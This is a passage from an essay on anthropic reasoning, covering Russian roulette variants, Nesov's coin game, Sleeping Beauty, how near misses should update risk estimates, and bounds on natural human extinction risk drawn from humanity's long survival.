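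The player learns how much is in the pot in one case and that her captor is asleep in the other. But the commenter's claim was about how dangerous the gun is, and the player's view of that hasn't changed.

### A drum that nobody spins again

Even "how dangerous the gun is" can mean two things. In the last game of the previous section, the player knows that the gun holds one bullet, that the vase is worth 4R, and that nobody spins the drum again after the first pull.

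| Empty chambers so far | Bullets in the gun | Chance that the next pull fires | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | Pull |
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | Pull or quit, equally good |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | Quit |

Each empty chamber rules out one place the bullet could be, so she changes her mind about where it is but never about what the gun holds. The commenter's claim is therefore true if it concerns the next pull, but not if it concerns the gun's contents.

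These two beliefs can move in opposite directions. Suppose the gun is equally likely to hold any number of bullets from one to five, nobody spins the drum between pulls, and the vase is worth 0.9R. As before, a pull is worthwhile if the chance of an empty chamber is above 47.4%. For the first five pulls, that chance is 50%, 53%, 56%, 53% and 42%, so she should pull four times and then quit. If she survives all four, her probability that the gun holds only one bullet will have risen from 20% to 83%. She should still stop, because she has used up four of the five safe chambers in a one-bullet gun.

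### A gun loaded on the toss of a coin

In September 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down before its first planned collisions. Some people remarked that if it had worked, it might have destroyed the Earth, leaving nobody to notice. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, asked how many breakdowns it would take to make this a believable explanation for the failures.

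One reader, Z. M. Davis, calculated that thirteen failures would outweigh starting odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly. Davis assumed that a harmless collider would fail one time in five. If the collider is deadly, anyone still alive to look is certain to see a failure. Each failure would then favour the deadly collider by five to one.

Another commenter, simon2, replied that failures should not move the estimate at all, since a failure is just as likely whether or not the collider would destroy the Earth if it ran. Davis had left out the evidence from survival, the same mistake that produced the correction of 5.5 for volcanic eruptions. People are certain to survive an attempt to run a harmless collider, but they survive an attempt to run a deadly one only if it fails, which happens one time in five. Their survival therefore favours the harmless collider by five to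 one, which exactly cancels Davis's factor.

Nesov turned the puzzle into a choice in *No Anthropic Evidence*. Somebody tosses a coin, hides the result, and loads a gun only if the coin landed tails. The player may then toss her own coin for a large number of rounds. Nothing happens when her coin lands heads, but tails triggers the gun, which kills her if it is loaded and otherwise leaves her free to go. She can also quit before any toss, with a 75% chance of being shot at the exit, whatever the hidden coin showed. The question is whether she should quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

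Her coin was exactly as likely to land heads with a loaded gun as with an empty one, so after all those heads her belief that the gun is loaded should stay at 50%. If she keeps tossing, she will die only if it is loaded. That 50% risk is lower than the 75% risk of the alternative, so she should play on. If she instead reasoned that she could only have seen so many heads because tails would have killed her, and concluded that the gun must be loaded, she would wrongly take the 75% risk to avoid almost certain death.

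Several readers said that after 1,000 heads they would suspect the coin. They would be right to, but a trick coin gives the player no evidence about the gun.

King's deadly coin was different, because a harmless coin was more likely than a fair one to land on zero seven times. This is consistent with Nesov's general rule that the possibility of dying should affect a belief only if it changes the probability of something the player observed.

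How sure a player should be that her gun is empty depends on what she observed. One reader argued that if a million people each tossed a coin 1,000 times, about half would survive, nearly all of them with empty guns, so a survivor should think her gun is empty. This is right for someone who knows only that she has survived. Suppose a player can't see her coin or hear the gun click, and must keep playing even after a harmless tails. If she survives three tosses, she should be 89% sure that the gun is empty, because survival was certain with an empty gun and had a 1 in 8 chance with a loaded one. A player who sees her coin land heads three times should be only 50% sure, because three heads had a 1 in 8 chance either way. The reader had misread the problem and agreed with Nesov after looking again.

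### Counting the branches where she is dead

A commenter described a version of the game in which the player should quit after a single heads. It assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. The player's own coin is quantum, so it lands heads in half of her branches and tails in the rest. The hidden coin stands for a fact that is the same in every branch, such as a digit of pi or whether the laws of physics make the collider deadly. So the gun is either loaded in all of her branches or empty in all of them.

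Suppose she values survival by the natural logarithm of the share of her branches that survive. The logarithm falls by about 0.69 every time the share halves, so losing half of her remaining branches is equally bad however few remain. She scores a plan by averaging its logarithms for the loaded gun and the empty one.

| Plan | Share surviving if the gun is loaded | Share surviving if it is empty | Average share | Average logarithm |
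|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 25% | 25% | 25% | −1.39 |
| Toss, and quit after one heads | 12.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | −1.27 |
| Toss, and quit after two heads | 6.25% | 81.25% | 43.75% | −1.49 |
| Never quit in 1,000 rounds | almost none | 100% | 50% | −347 |

If she cares about the average share, she should never quit, as Nesov said. If she uses the logarithm, she should toss once and quit if the coin lands heads.

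One toss changes the best action from tossing to quitting, even though the gun is still 50% likely to be loaded and the next toss still has a 25% chance of killing her. The best action changes because a second toss can gain less than the first. Compared with quitting at once, the first toss halves the number of survivors if the gun is loaded and multiplies it by 2.5 if the gun is empty, so it is worth making at even odds. A second toss would halve the survivors again if the gun is loaded but multiply them by only 1.3 if it is empty, because half of her branches are already free.

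To follow this plan, she has to keep counting the branches she is no longer in. If she counted only the future of her present branch, she would face the same choice after every heads as she did at the start. She would toss again each time, always meaning to quit after the next heads.

Wei Dai devised *updateless decision theory*, in which a person picks the strategy that looks best before she has observed anything, and follows it without first updating her beliefs. He explained the result by comparing it to money. A 20% chance of losing $100 can be better than a 10% chance, if the loss in the second case would come only when you are already poorest. Playing on is like the 10% chance, since it kills either everyone or no one. Quitting after 1,000 heads saves a quarter of a tiny number of branches if the gun is loaded, and loses three-quarters of an equally tiny number if it is empty. Someone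 may reasonably prefer to quit, because if the gun is loaded, those few branches are all that is left. Wei Dai suggested that people who feel a long run of heads is evidence of danger may really have a preference of this kind.

Caring about logarithms of quantum branches is less exotic than it looks. Imagine a thousand space colonies that all rely on the same kind of machine, which is either safe everywhere or deadly everywhere. Each plays Nesov's game with its own coin. If they all quit without tossing, about 250 survive. If they all toss once and quit on heads, about 125 survive if the machine is deadly and 625 if it is safe. A founder who wanted above all to avoid losing every colony might well tell them to quit on heads after that one toss, although a colony that has just tossed heads knows no more about the machine than before.

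The logarithm can change which plan is better if the gun is the same in every branch. The share of branches that survives quitting after one heads is then either 12.5% or 62.5%, and the player takes the logarithm of each before averaging. One reader objected that quitting after one heads carries a 62.5% risk of death and never quitting carries a 50% risk, and that taking the logarithm of two fixed numbers doesn't change which is larger. This would be right if the hidden coin were also a quantum coin, since 37.5% of all the branches would then survive under the first plan and 50% under the second.

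Another reader thought the player's belief should change, and compared her to someone who is given a slip of paper. Four slips show the four possible results of two coin tosses, and stand for the branches where the gun is empty. A fifth slip shows two heads, the only result anyone could survive with a loaded gun. Somebody tosses another coin and gives the person the fifth slip if it lands tails, or one of the other four at random if it lands heads. If the person's slip shows two heads, the probability that this coin landed tails is 4/5.

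A player who reasoned this way would quit after two heads, because her probability that the gun was loaded would then be above 75%. Quitting then is worse than never quitting when measured by the average share, and worse even than quitting at once when measured by the logarithm. The comparison is wrong because it guarantees you a slip when the coin lands tails, as if you were sure to survive a loaded gun. To account for the deaths, that case should also have four slips, three of them blank. The probability would then still be 1/2 after you drew two heads.

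### Sleeping Beauty

A decision can also count more than once without any quantum branches. In the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How probable should she think tails is?

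*Halfers* say the probability of tails is 1/2. They reason that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed, so she learns nothing from waking. *Thirders*, named for the 1/3 they give to heads, say the probability of tails is 2/3. They point out that there are three possible wakings, which she cannot tell apart, and that two of them follow tails. Halfers are applying SSA, and thirders SIA.

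Halfers can still accept that an ordinary survivor should update. Beauty was certain to wake whichever way the coin fell, but a Russian roulette player's chance of surviving depended on how many bullets the revolver held.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probability aside and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since she can't tell the wakings apart, she will buy a ticket every time or not at all. On Sunday, when everyone agrees that tails has a probability of 1/2, she can work out which she would prefer. If the price is x pounds and all her winnings go towards the same goal, buying is worth

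1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2.

She should therefore buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound, or about 67p. If she cares instead about the average result per waking, buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p.

Suppose the price is 60p and she adds up her winnings. She should refuse a single ticket offered on Sunday, because she would lose 10p on average. When she wakes, she should buy, because buying at every waking gains her 10p on average. She can believe throughout that tails has a probability of 1/2. Buying becomes worthwhile only because, if she buys whenever she wakes, she gets two tickets if the coin landed tails.

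Armstrong gets from Sunday's reasoning to the choice on waking by assuming that a person can commit her later selves to a decision, provided they remember the commitment and want the same things. Beauty meets the first condition because the drug erases her memory of Monday but not of Sunday. Some versions of the problem have no Sunday, because a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. For these, Armstrong adds the principle that how a problem came about doesn't matter, so long as the people, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. The newly created people should therefore buy at the same prices as Beauty. Anyone who accepts this principle can also answer King's worry about dangers that began before he was born, since a survivor could follow the plan she would have made if she had been there at the start.

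Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* extends this to people who are not identical. They look for a connection between their decisions, such as "we will all choose alike," that would hold if they all believed in it. They then act on that connection and use only the ordinary probability of each possible world. Armstrong claims only that people who follow this theory can make gains that others miss, not that it is the ideal theory of decision.

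The most Beauty should pay also depends on whom she cares about. If she averages over herself and eight people outside the experiment, her limit rises from 50p to about 64p, and it approaches 67p as the number of outsiders grows. Armstrong compares this to the reference class problem in SSA, where the answer depends on which group you count yourself in.

### Putting the second waking in the belief or in the stakes

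Thirders can say that all this is unnecessary. If Beauty believes on waking that tails has a probability of 2/3, the ordinary expected value to her of a ticket that pays £1 on tails is 67p. On this view, she refused to pay 60p on Sunday and accepts on Monday because her belief has changed, as the commenter on the vase game would have predicted.

They also have a good argument for 2/3. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. On waking, she should give a probability of 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If they then tell her that it is not Tuesday after heads, three equally likely combinations remain, and two of them have tails, so the probability of tails is 2/3. She now seems to know just what she knows in the original problem. A halfer has to say that it matters how she came to know it, because in the original problem she could not have been awake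 on Tuesday after heads.

But what Beauty pays doesn't show what she believes. As Armstrong notes, a halfer who takes both purchases into account will generally choose as a thirder does who considers only the ticket in front of her. And a thirder who takes both purchases into account will pay too much. She values buying at

2/3 × 2(1 − x) + 1/3 × (−x) = 4/3 − 5x/3,

which is positive for any price below 80p. At 75p, she would gain 50p if the coin landed tails and lose 75p if it landed heads, an average loss of 12.5p as judged on Sunday. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her belief and once in the stakes.

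King's test for the deadly coin, in which Timmy gets cookies for accurate forecasts, doesn't settle the matter either. Beauty does best for Timmy by saying that tails has a probability of 2/3 if he gets cookies for every waking, but 1/2 if he gets the average number per waking. Armstrong mentions a similar result for forecasts of alien life in the comments on *Anthropics made easy?*. King's player avoided the problem because she made each forecast only once.

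In the post itself, Armstrong said that Beauty's odds stay at 50–50, but that she should usually act as if they were 2/3 to 1/3. Even someone who thinks the right belief is 2/3 has a good reason to separate belief from policy this way. If Beauty took her probability from the price she was willing to pay, it would be 67% when she adds up her winnings, 50% when she averages them, and 64% when she includes eight strangers in the average. It would be odd for her belief about how the coin landed to depend on how much she cares about strangers.

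Armstrong goes further and argues that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. He points out that the usual arguments for having probabilities at all, such as those from betting and long-run frequencies, don't settle whether the answer is 1/2 or 2/3. That is a serious difficulty, but it seems too soon to give up on the question, because Beauty could still lie in bed and wonder whether the coin had landed tails even if nobody offered her a ticket.

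## What near misses tell a survivor

A willing player of the vase game never got a useful warning, because the only shot that could have persuaded her to stop also ended the game. A *near miss* is an event that could have been fatal but was not. Someone who has had one knows that something dangerous happened and can still respond.

It is less obvious what she should conclude. Her danger depends on how often the event happens and how often it kills when it does. An event that happens one year in ten and kills half the time carries a 5% risk of death each year. So does one that happens every other year and kills one time in ten. Surviving such an event gives her the bad news that it happens and the good news that it doesn't always kill.

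### A village below a volcano

After their one-event formula, Ćirković and colleagues sketched a model of a whole series of events in which both numbers are unknown. They had planets in mind, but a village below a volcano will do. In each decade there is a chance α of an eruption, and each eruption has a chance β of destroying the village and everyone in it. Suppose N decades have passed with k eruptions, and the village survived them all. The likelihood of that history is

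C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among N decades. Ćirković and colleagues used uniform priors, which treat every value of α and β from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

With these priors, the villagers should expect an eruption in a given decade with probability (k + 1)/(N + 2), and should expect an eruption to destroy the village with probability 1/(k + 2). The posteriors for α and β are independent, so the expected danger per decade is the product:

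(k + 1) / ((N + 2)(k + 2)).

(The published formula for the posterior divides by a constant where it should multiply, but this doesn't affect the shape of the distribution.)

Before any evidence, the danger is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. These are the estimates after ten decades:

| Eruptions survived | Expected chance of an eruption | Expected chance that an eruption destroys the village | Expected danger per decade |
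|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Each near miss raises the estimated frequency and lowers the estimated lethality. Here the first effect is stronger, so the estimated danger rises with the number of near misses. But every figure in the last column is far below 25%, because the village has survived ten decades in every row.

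In this model, a near miss is always worse news than a quiet decade. It can still leave the villagers less worried than they were at the start of the decade, because surviving the decade is itself evidence that the danger is lower. The estimated danger falls from 25% to 22% if the village survives an eruption in the first decade, and to 17% if that decade is quiet.

A traveller who knows only that the village has survived ten decades should put the danger at 5.8%. If she then hears that there was exactly one eruption, her estimate should drop slightly, to 5.6%, because she would have expected two or three.

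Ćirković and colleagues proposed simulating many such worlds, and expected the frequencies and lethalities among the survivors to be strongly biased. They would be, because survivors mostly live in the safer worlds, but the posterior already accounts for this bias, as it does with Howard's jars.

The estimates can also change what the villagers should do. Suppose moving away is worthwhile if the danger is above 5% a decade. After ten quiet decades they should stay, but if one of those decades had an eruption, they should leave. At the original 25% nobody should have settled there, but the villagers' ancestors made that choice for them, so they are in the position of someone forced to play.

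### When a near miss should reassure

Other priors can reverse the result. A convenient way to describe a prior is as an imaginary record, to which real cases are then added. The uniform prior for frequency is like having seen two decades, one with an eruption. The uniform prior for lethality is like having seen two eruptions, one of which destroyed a village. Let a be the number of eruptions in the imaginary record of frequency, and c the number in the imaginary record of lethality. For a given number of decades, the expected danger is proportional to

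(a + k) / (c + k).

This rises with each near miss if a is smaller than c, and falls if a is larger. With uniform priors, a is 1 and c is 2, so near misses raise it.

Now suppose the villagers start with uniform priors and then hear that a similar volcano erupted in four of the last eight decades, but not whether anyone survived. Their a is now 5 and their c is still 2. They still put the danger at 25% to begin with, but after ten decades of their own they should put it at 12.5% with no near misses, 10% with one and 6.3% with ten. Because they already had a fair idea of how often volcanoes erupt, they mainly learn from their near misses that eruptions are survivable.

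Thomas's Jack, at the opposite extreme, knows exactly how deadly eruptions are, so each one he finds in the rocks can only raise his estimate of the danger.

The right response also depends on the decision. When the volcano starts to smoke, the villagers have to decide whether to flee, and how often it erupts no longer matters. With uniform priors and ten quiet decades behind them, they should give the eruption a 50% chance of destroying the village. If they have survived ten eruptions in ten decades, they should give it only an 8.3% chance. Those ten near misses are a reason not to live there, because they suggest that eruptions are frequent, but they are also a reason to stay through the next eruption, because they suggest that it probably won't destroy the village.

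### A warning in time

A near miss can be useful even to someone who chose to play. Suppose the vase game has one to five loaded chambers, with each number equally likely. Each cartridge has a 50% chance of being a blank, which makes a noise, pays nothing and leaves the vase intact. After a blank, the player may continue or quit. The vase is worth 3R.

At the start, never quitting is worth 3.48R, so she should play. If the first pull fires a blank, she should suspect that many chambers are loaded. Never quitting is then worth only 2R, which is less than the vase, and any more cautious way of playing on is also worth less than the vase, so she should quit. A player who plans to quit if the first shot is a blank and to play on otherwise can expect 3.73R, and the extra 0.25R comes entirely from her response to the near miss.

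### dr_s's bag of blanks

dr_s's own game with blanks works the other way round. The player knows that three of the six chambers are loaded, and somebody spins the drum before every pull. The cartridges come from a bag with an unknown share b of blanks, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The payoffs are the same as before. Never quitting is worth R/(1 − b), so playing is better than taking the vase if b is greater than 1 − R/V.

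dr_s thought that a player who sees very few blanks should be worried. Half the chambers are loaded, so if none of the loaded ones has come up, she may be seeing only what players with a bag of real bullets can see before they lose. To capture this, dr_s took survival for granted at every pull. Given that the player survives a pull, the chance that it was a blank is b/(1 + b), and the chance that it was an empty chamber is 1/(1 + b). After ten empty chambers and no blanks, this rule lowers the expected share of blanks from 0.50 to 0.12.

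Ordinary updating leaves it at 0.50. Three chambers are empty whatever is in the bag, so finding an empty chamber is equally likely for every value of b and is no evidence about b.

| What the player takes into account after ten empty chambers | Expected share of blanks |
|---|---|
| Only that she has survived ten pulls | 0.83 |
| Only what she saw, taking survival for granted (dr_s's rule) | 0.12 |
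| Both | 0.50 |

As with Jack's eruptions, her survival and what she saw given survival point in opposite directions, and here they exactly offset each other.

In the comments, dr_s noticed that survival alone is evidence of safety and wondered how to combine it with the evidence from the blanks. We can multiply the likelihoods. If the player has seen L blanks in N pulls, the likelihood of surviving is proportional to (1 + b)ᴺ, and the likelihood of what she saw, given survival, is proportional to bᴸ/(1 + b)ᴺ. Their product is proportional to bᴸ, which depends on the number of blanks but not on the number of empty chambers.

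This is therefore another game in which nothing she sees while still playing should make her more afraid of the bag or give her a reason to stop. She already knows how often a loaded chamber comes up, so a blank is evidence only that loaded chambers are less deadly than she feared. One blank should raise her expected share of blanks from 0.50 to 0.67, and a second should raise it to 0.75.

### Why the wrong rule finds the right share

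dr_s defended the rule by pointing out that, on average, it converges on the true share of blanks. This is correct. If half the cartridges are blanks, about a third of the pulls that a long survivor remembers will have been blanks and two-thirds will have been empty chambers. The rule's best estimate is the number of blanks divided by the number of empty chambers, which is one half. Ordinary updating would leave that survivor nearly certain that her bag held almost nothing but blanks.

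That counts less in dr_s's favour than it seems to, because there are so few such survivors. Suppose a million players have bags that are half blanks and half real bullets, and another million have bags of only blanks. After 30 pulls, about 180 of the first million are still playing, along with everyone in the second. Among the players who have seen exactly ten blanks and twenty empty chambers, about 27 have the half-and-half bags and about 28,000 have the harmless ones.

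dr_s's rule gives all of these players a best estimate of one half, which is right for the 27 and wrong for the 28,000. The rule does well for players with a given bag who happen to last a long time, but a player doesn't know which bag she has. How long she has lasted is some of her best evidence about that, and the rule throws it away.

### The simulation

dr_s also ran a numerical simulation of the game for many combinations of b and V. Each simulated turn began with a pull, and then the players still in the game decided whether to quit. They estimated b by dr_s's rule, put the estimate into R/(1 − b), and quit if the result was less than V. dr_s then compared their average winnings with the best possible result for each combination.

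Players did badly in two kinds of game. When the vase was worth little and the bag held few blanks, most of them kept playing and lost before they could learn how bad the odds were. dr_s considered this the most typical example of the anthropic shadow. When the vase was valuable and the bag held many blanks, a slightly unlucky run led players to quit a game they should have stayed in.

The results also changed abruptly when V was about 1.8R, which dr_s at first took for a bug. Above that value, every player whose first chamber was empty quit immediately. One empty chamber lowers the estimate of b from 0.50 to 0.44, which lowers the estimated value of the game from 2R to R/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8R. If the vase is worth 1.9R, a player who follows the rule should start. If she pulls the trigger and wins R, she then quits because she now values the game at less than the vase.

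All the simulated players followed dr_s's rule, so the simulation can't show that the rule is better than ordinary updating.

### The nearly harmless bag

The players in the simulation calculated their winnings by putting the average share of blanks into the formula, which gives 2R when the average is 0.50. While writing up the simulation, dr_s noticed that they could instead have calculated the winnings for every possible bag and averaged those. With a uniform prior that average is infinite, because a player whose bag is almost all blanks can keep collecting rewards almost for ever.

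No real player can do that. If she can make at most 100 pulls, never quitting is worth about 4.5R on average before she starts. Nearly half of this comes from the 10% of bags that are more than 90% blanks. The average rises to about 6.8R with a limit of 1,000 pulls and about 13.7R with a limit of a million.

dr_s saw a philosophical difference between the two calculations. One player first judges how likely things are and only then makes a cautious estimate of what she can win. The other lets a tiny chance of enormous winnings outweigh everything else, and dr_s hinted that arguments about existential risk divide people in the same way.

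If each reward is worth R to her, the second player's calculation is right. The first player's repeats the mistake of valuing the original vase game at R instead of 1.74R. But dr_s was right to be uneasy. With a vase worth 3R and a limit of 100 pulls, the second player should play, even though the vase would be the better choice for about two-thirds of the possible bags. Her decision depends heavily on how probable she thinks a nearly harmless bag is, and she may have little basis for that estimate.

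### What people do after a near miss

Psychologists have found that people often take a near miss as a sign that all is well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, had failed, or had escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who had failed.

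NASA had made a similar mistake with its space shuttles. Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, insulating foam broke off during launches, and the agency treated the flights that came home safely as successes. BYU News's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that the accident investigators blamed NASA's safety climate for the agency failing to recognize the foam loss as a near miss.

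Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, two groups read the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about near misses chose riskier options. They also felt that the risk was lower, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggested that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

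This matters because a lower estimate might have been reasonable. A villager with little other evidence should fear eruptions less after surviving one. But people who already have good data should hardly change their estimate. If 40 of 100 earlier attempts failed, one more attempt that doesn't fail lowers the failure rate only from 40% to 39.6%, which will rarely justify a different choice.

How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a resilient near miss and contrasts it with a vulnerable one, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. People who hear how close the harm came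 are more likely to take precautions against the next hazard.

Dillon thinks near misses affect people's sense of the danger or the consequences, not their judgement of how likely the event is. If so, these people resemble the man in suede shoes, who changed what he did without changing his probability of rain. But he had noticed that getting soaked would do more harm, whereas describing the same escape differently doesn't change how much harm the next storm would do.

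Some of the difference may still be sensible. If a well-built wall saved a house from a mudslide, the wall will probably help again. The owner has less reason to relax if the house survived because a few trees happened to stand in the right place.

Gambling experiments make it easier to separate feelings from evidence. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* (Wu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017), 51 volunteers in one experiment and 104 in another bet on a wheel of fortune. In the first, they bet between 10p and 90p on each of 76 spins. Sometimes the spinner stopped on a segment that paid nothing, just 1.8 degrees from one that would have cost them ten times their bet. These narrow escapes made people feel luckier. But they were asked how lucky they felt, and someone can feel lucky about the last spin without believing the next one is any safer.

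### After real hurricanes and fires

Surveys after real disasters give a more mixed picture. In 2019 Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida and then turned away. De Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions*, surveyed 871 people on the coast during the threat and 255 of them again afterwards. The average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, which was statistically significant. People's estimates of the yearly probability of a flood at their own homes, and of the damage it would cause, did not change significantly.

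This fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people's feelings about a risk can change without a change in their estimate of its probability. But the first survey took place while a hurricane was approaching, so people may have calmed down because it had gone. De Wolf and colleagues had no survey from before the threat, so they couldn't tell whether the near miss left people less worried than usual.

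Even during the threat, 59% of the respondents disagreed with the statement that they were worried about a flood at their home, although about 80% put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 100 or higher.

In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Later that year they had to decide what to do about Hurricane Fran. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in those decisions. Their finding gives little support to the idea that a near miss makes people ignore the next warning.

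After a wildfire narrowly missed their homes, residents' perception of the risk fell significantly, but they became more willing to take nine different precautions. Larsen, Howe and colleagues (2021) compared residents' answers about the time before and after the fire in *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire*, and concluded that the fire was both a "let-down" and a "wake-up call."

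The residents could reasonably have thought their houses were less likely to burn and still cleared the brush around them. A fire burns up fuel, so the risk may really have been lower for a while. The residents may also have learned how much they stood to lose or which precautions would help, and either could have made clearing the brush worthwhile.

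## What humanity's survival so far can justify

Our ancestors could not choose whether to live on a planet with asteroids and supervolcanoes. They were in forced play, so we may learn something from their long survival that we can still act on, as the woman with the vase did from five empty chambers. Nuclear weapons and particle accelerators are different because some people chose to build them, though most of the people they endanger had no more choice than our ancestors did.

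### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species, at least 200,000 years, to put an upper bound on the yearly chance that natural causes will wipe us out. If that chance is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of lasting 200,000 years |
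|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | less than one in a million |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Their method covers hazards that nobody has thought of, but it assumes that nature is no more dangerous to us than it was to our ancestors. The percentages behind these bounds are likelihoods, not posterior probabilities, so, as Thomas points out, someone who began with a strong enough belief in a high extinction rate could still hold it. But to keep believing in a rate of 1 in 14,000, they would need to have started with odds of about a million to one in its favour.

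Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about a selection effect. Humans may have needed a very long time to learn how to date fossils. If so, anyone able to study how long humanity has survived will find that it has survived a long time, however dangerous the world is.

Their main answer is that an ability which arises by chance can also arise early. Suppose a human species typically dies out after 1,000 years but needs a million years, on average, to develop science. Very few such species would develop it, and those that did would take only about 1,000 years on average. Their histories would therefore be short, whereas ours is long. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled science as a single chance step, the correction moved the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 at most, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

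The correction is much larger if science always takes the same time to develop. If that time is exactly 200,000 years, the paper's adjusted calculation gives every extinction rate the same likelihood, so we learn nothing about the rate from having survived. The paper treats a fixed time as implausible. At an average extinction rate of one per 10,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity could have been that lucky should also accept that it could have developed science early. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

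Thomas thinks that no correction is necessary, even if science takes a fixed time. We know that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and that it developed science within that time. The probability of both together is

F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that humans who last t years will have developed science by then. For natural hazards, F(t) does not depend on μ. It therefore cancels out when we compare two extinction rates, just as life's 10% chance of coming through one eruption cancelled out for Jack. The adjusted calculation took for granted that humans had lasted long enough to develop science, although that is itself strong evidence that extinction is rare.

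Thomas seems right, but the limits are about the same either way, unless developing science must take almost exactly as long as it took us.

Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on who is right, because we could have been here to study them whether or not they had died out. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is about one per 560,000 years. The typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years according to the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years. Smaller supervolcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the limit, but most of them probably don't threaten extinction. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba supereruption.

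Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also derive a stricter upper limit on the extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, from the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. This limit is less secure because most species in the genus died out, and counting only the lineage that survived can make the risk look too low. Still, how long the extinct species lasted suggests a rate of around one in a million a year, so the stricter limit may not be far wrong.

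### Dividing effort between nature and ourselves

These limits cap how much good protection against natural risks could do. Suppose man-made dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. Removing all natural risk would then do as much good as cutting the man-made risk by about 1% if the natural risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, or by about 71% if it is 1 in 14,000. Someone setting a budget might therefore act differently depending on which limit she accepts.

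Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that people with limited resources may do better to concentrate on man-made risks. This is a reasonable starting point, but the best use of the next million dollars also depends on how much it would reduce each risk. Searching for large asteroids might cheaply remove a small risk, while nobody may know how to use a million dollars to make nuclear war even slightly less likely.

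Man-made risk has to be estimated from other evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this involves far more speculation. They begin with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. On those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit on natural risk.

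But this compares the worst year of the nuclear age with an average year of natural risk. Averaged over the 81 years since 1945, the same risk is about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is well below 1 in 14,000, though still more than three times 1 in 870,000. The true average would be higher, because the other 80 years carried some risk too. Man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but Kennedy's odds are not enough to show it without the 1 in 870,000 limit on natural risk.

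Some hazards are partly natural and partly man-made. A disease that arises in animals can now cross the world by plane, so our ancestors' survival does not show that we would survive it. Their survival still limits how large a risk one can plausibly claim. Anyone who thinks such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have made natural diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 870 times if the lower limit is correct.

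### Cosmic disasters and physics experiments

For disasters that could destroy a planet, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on our survival. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and we could have been here to notice if one had.

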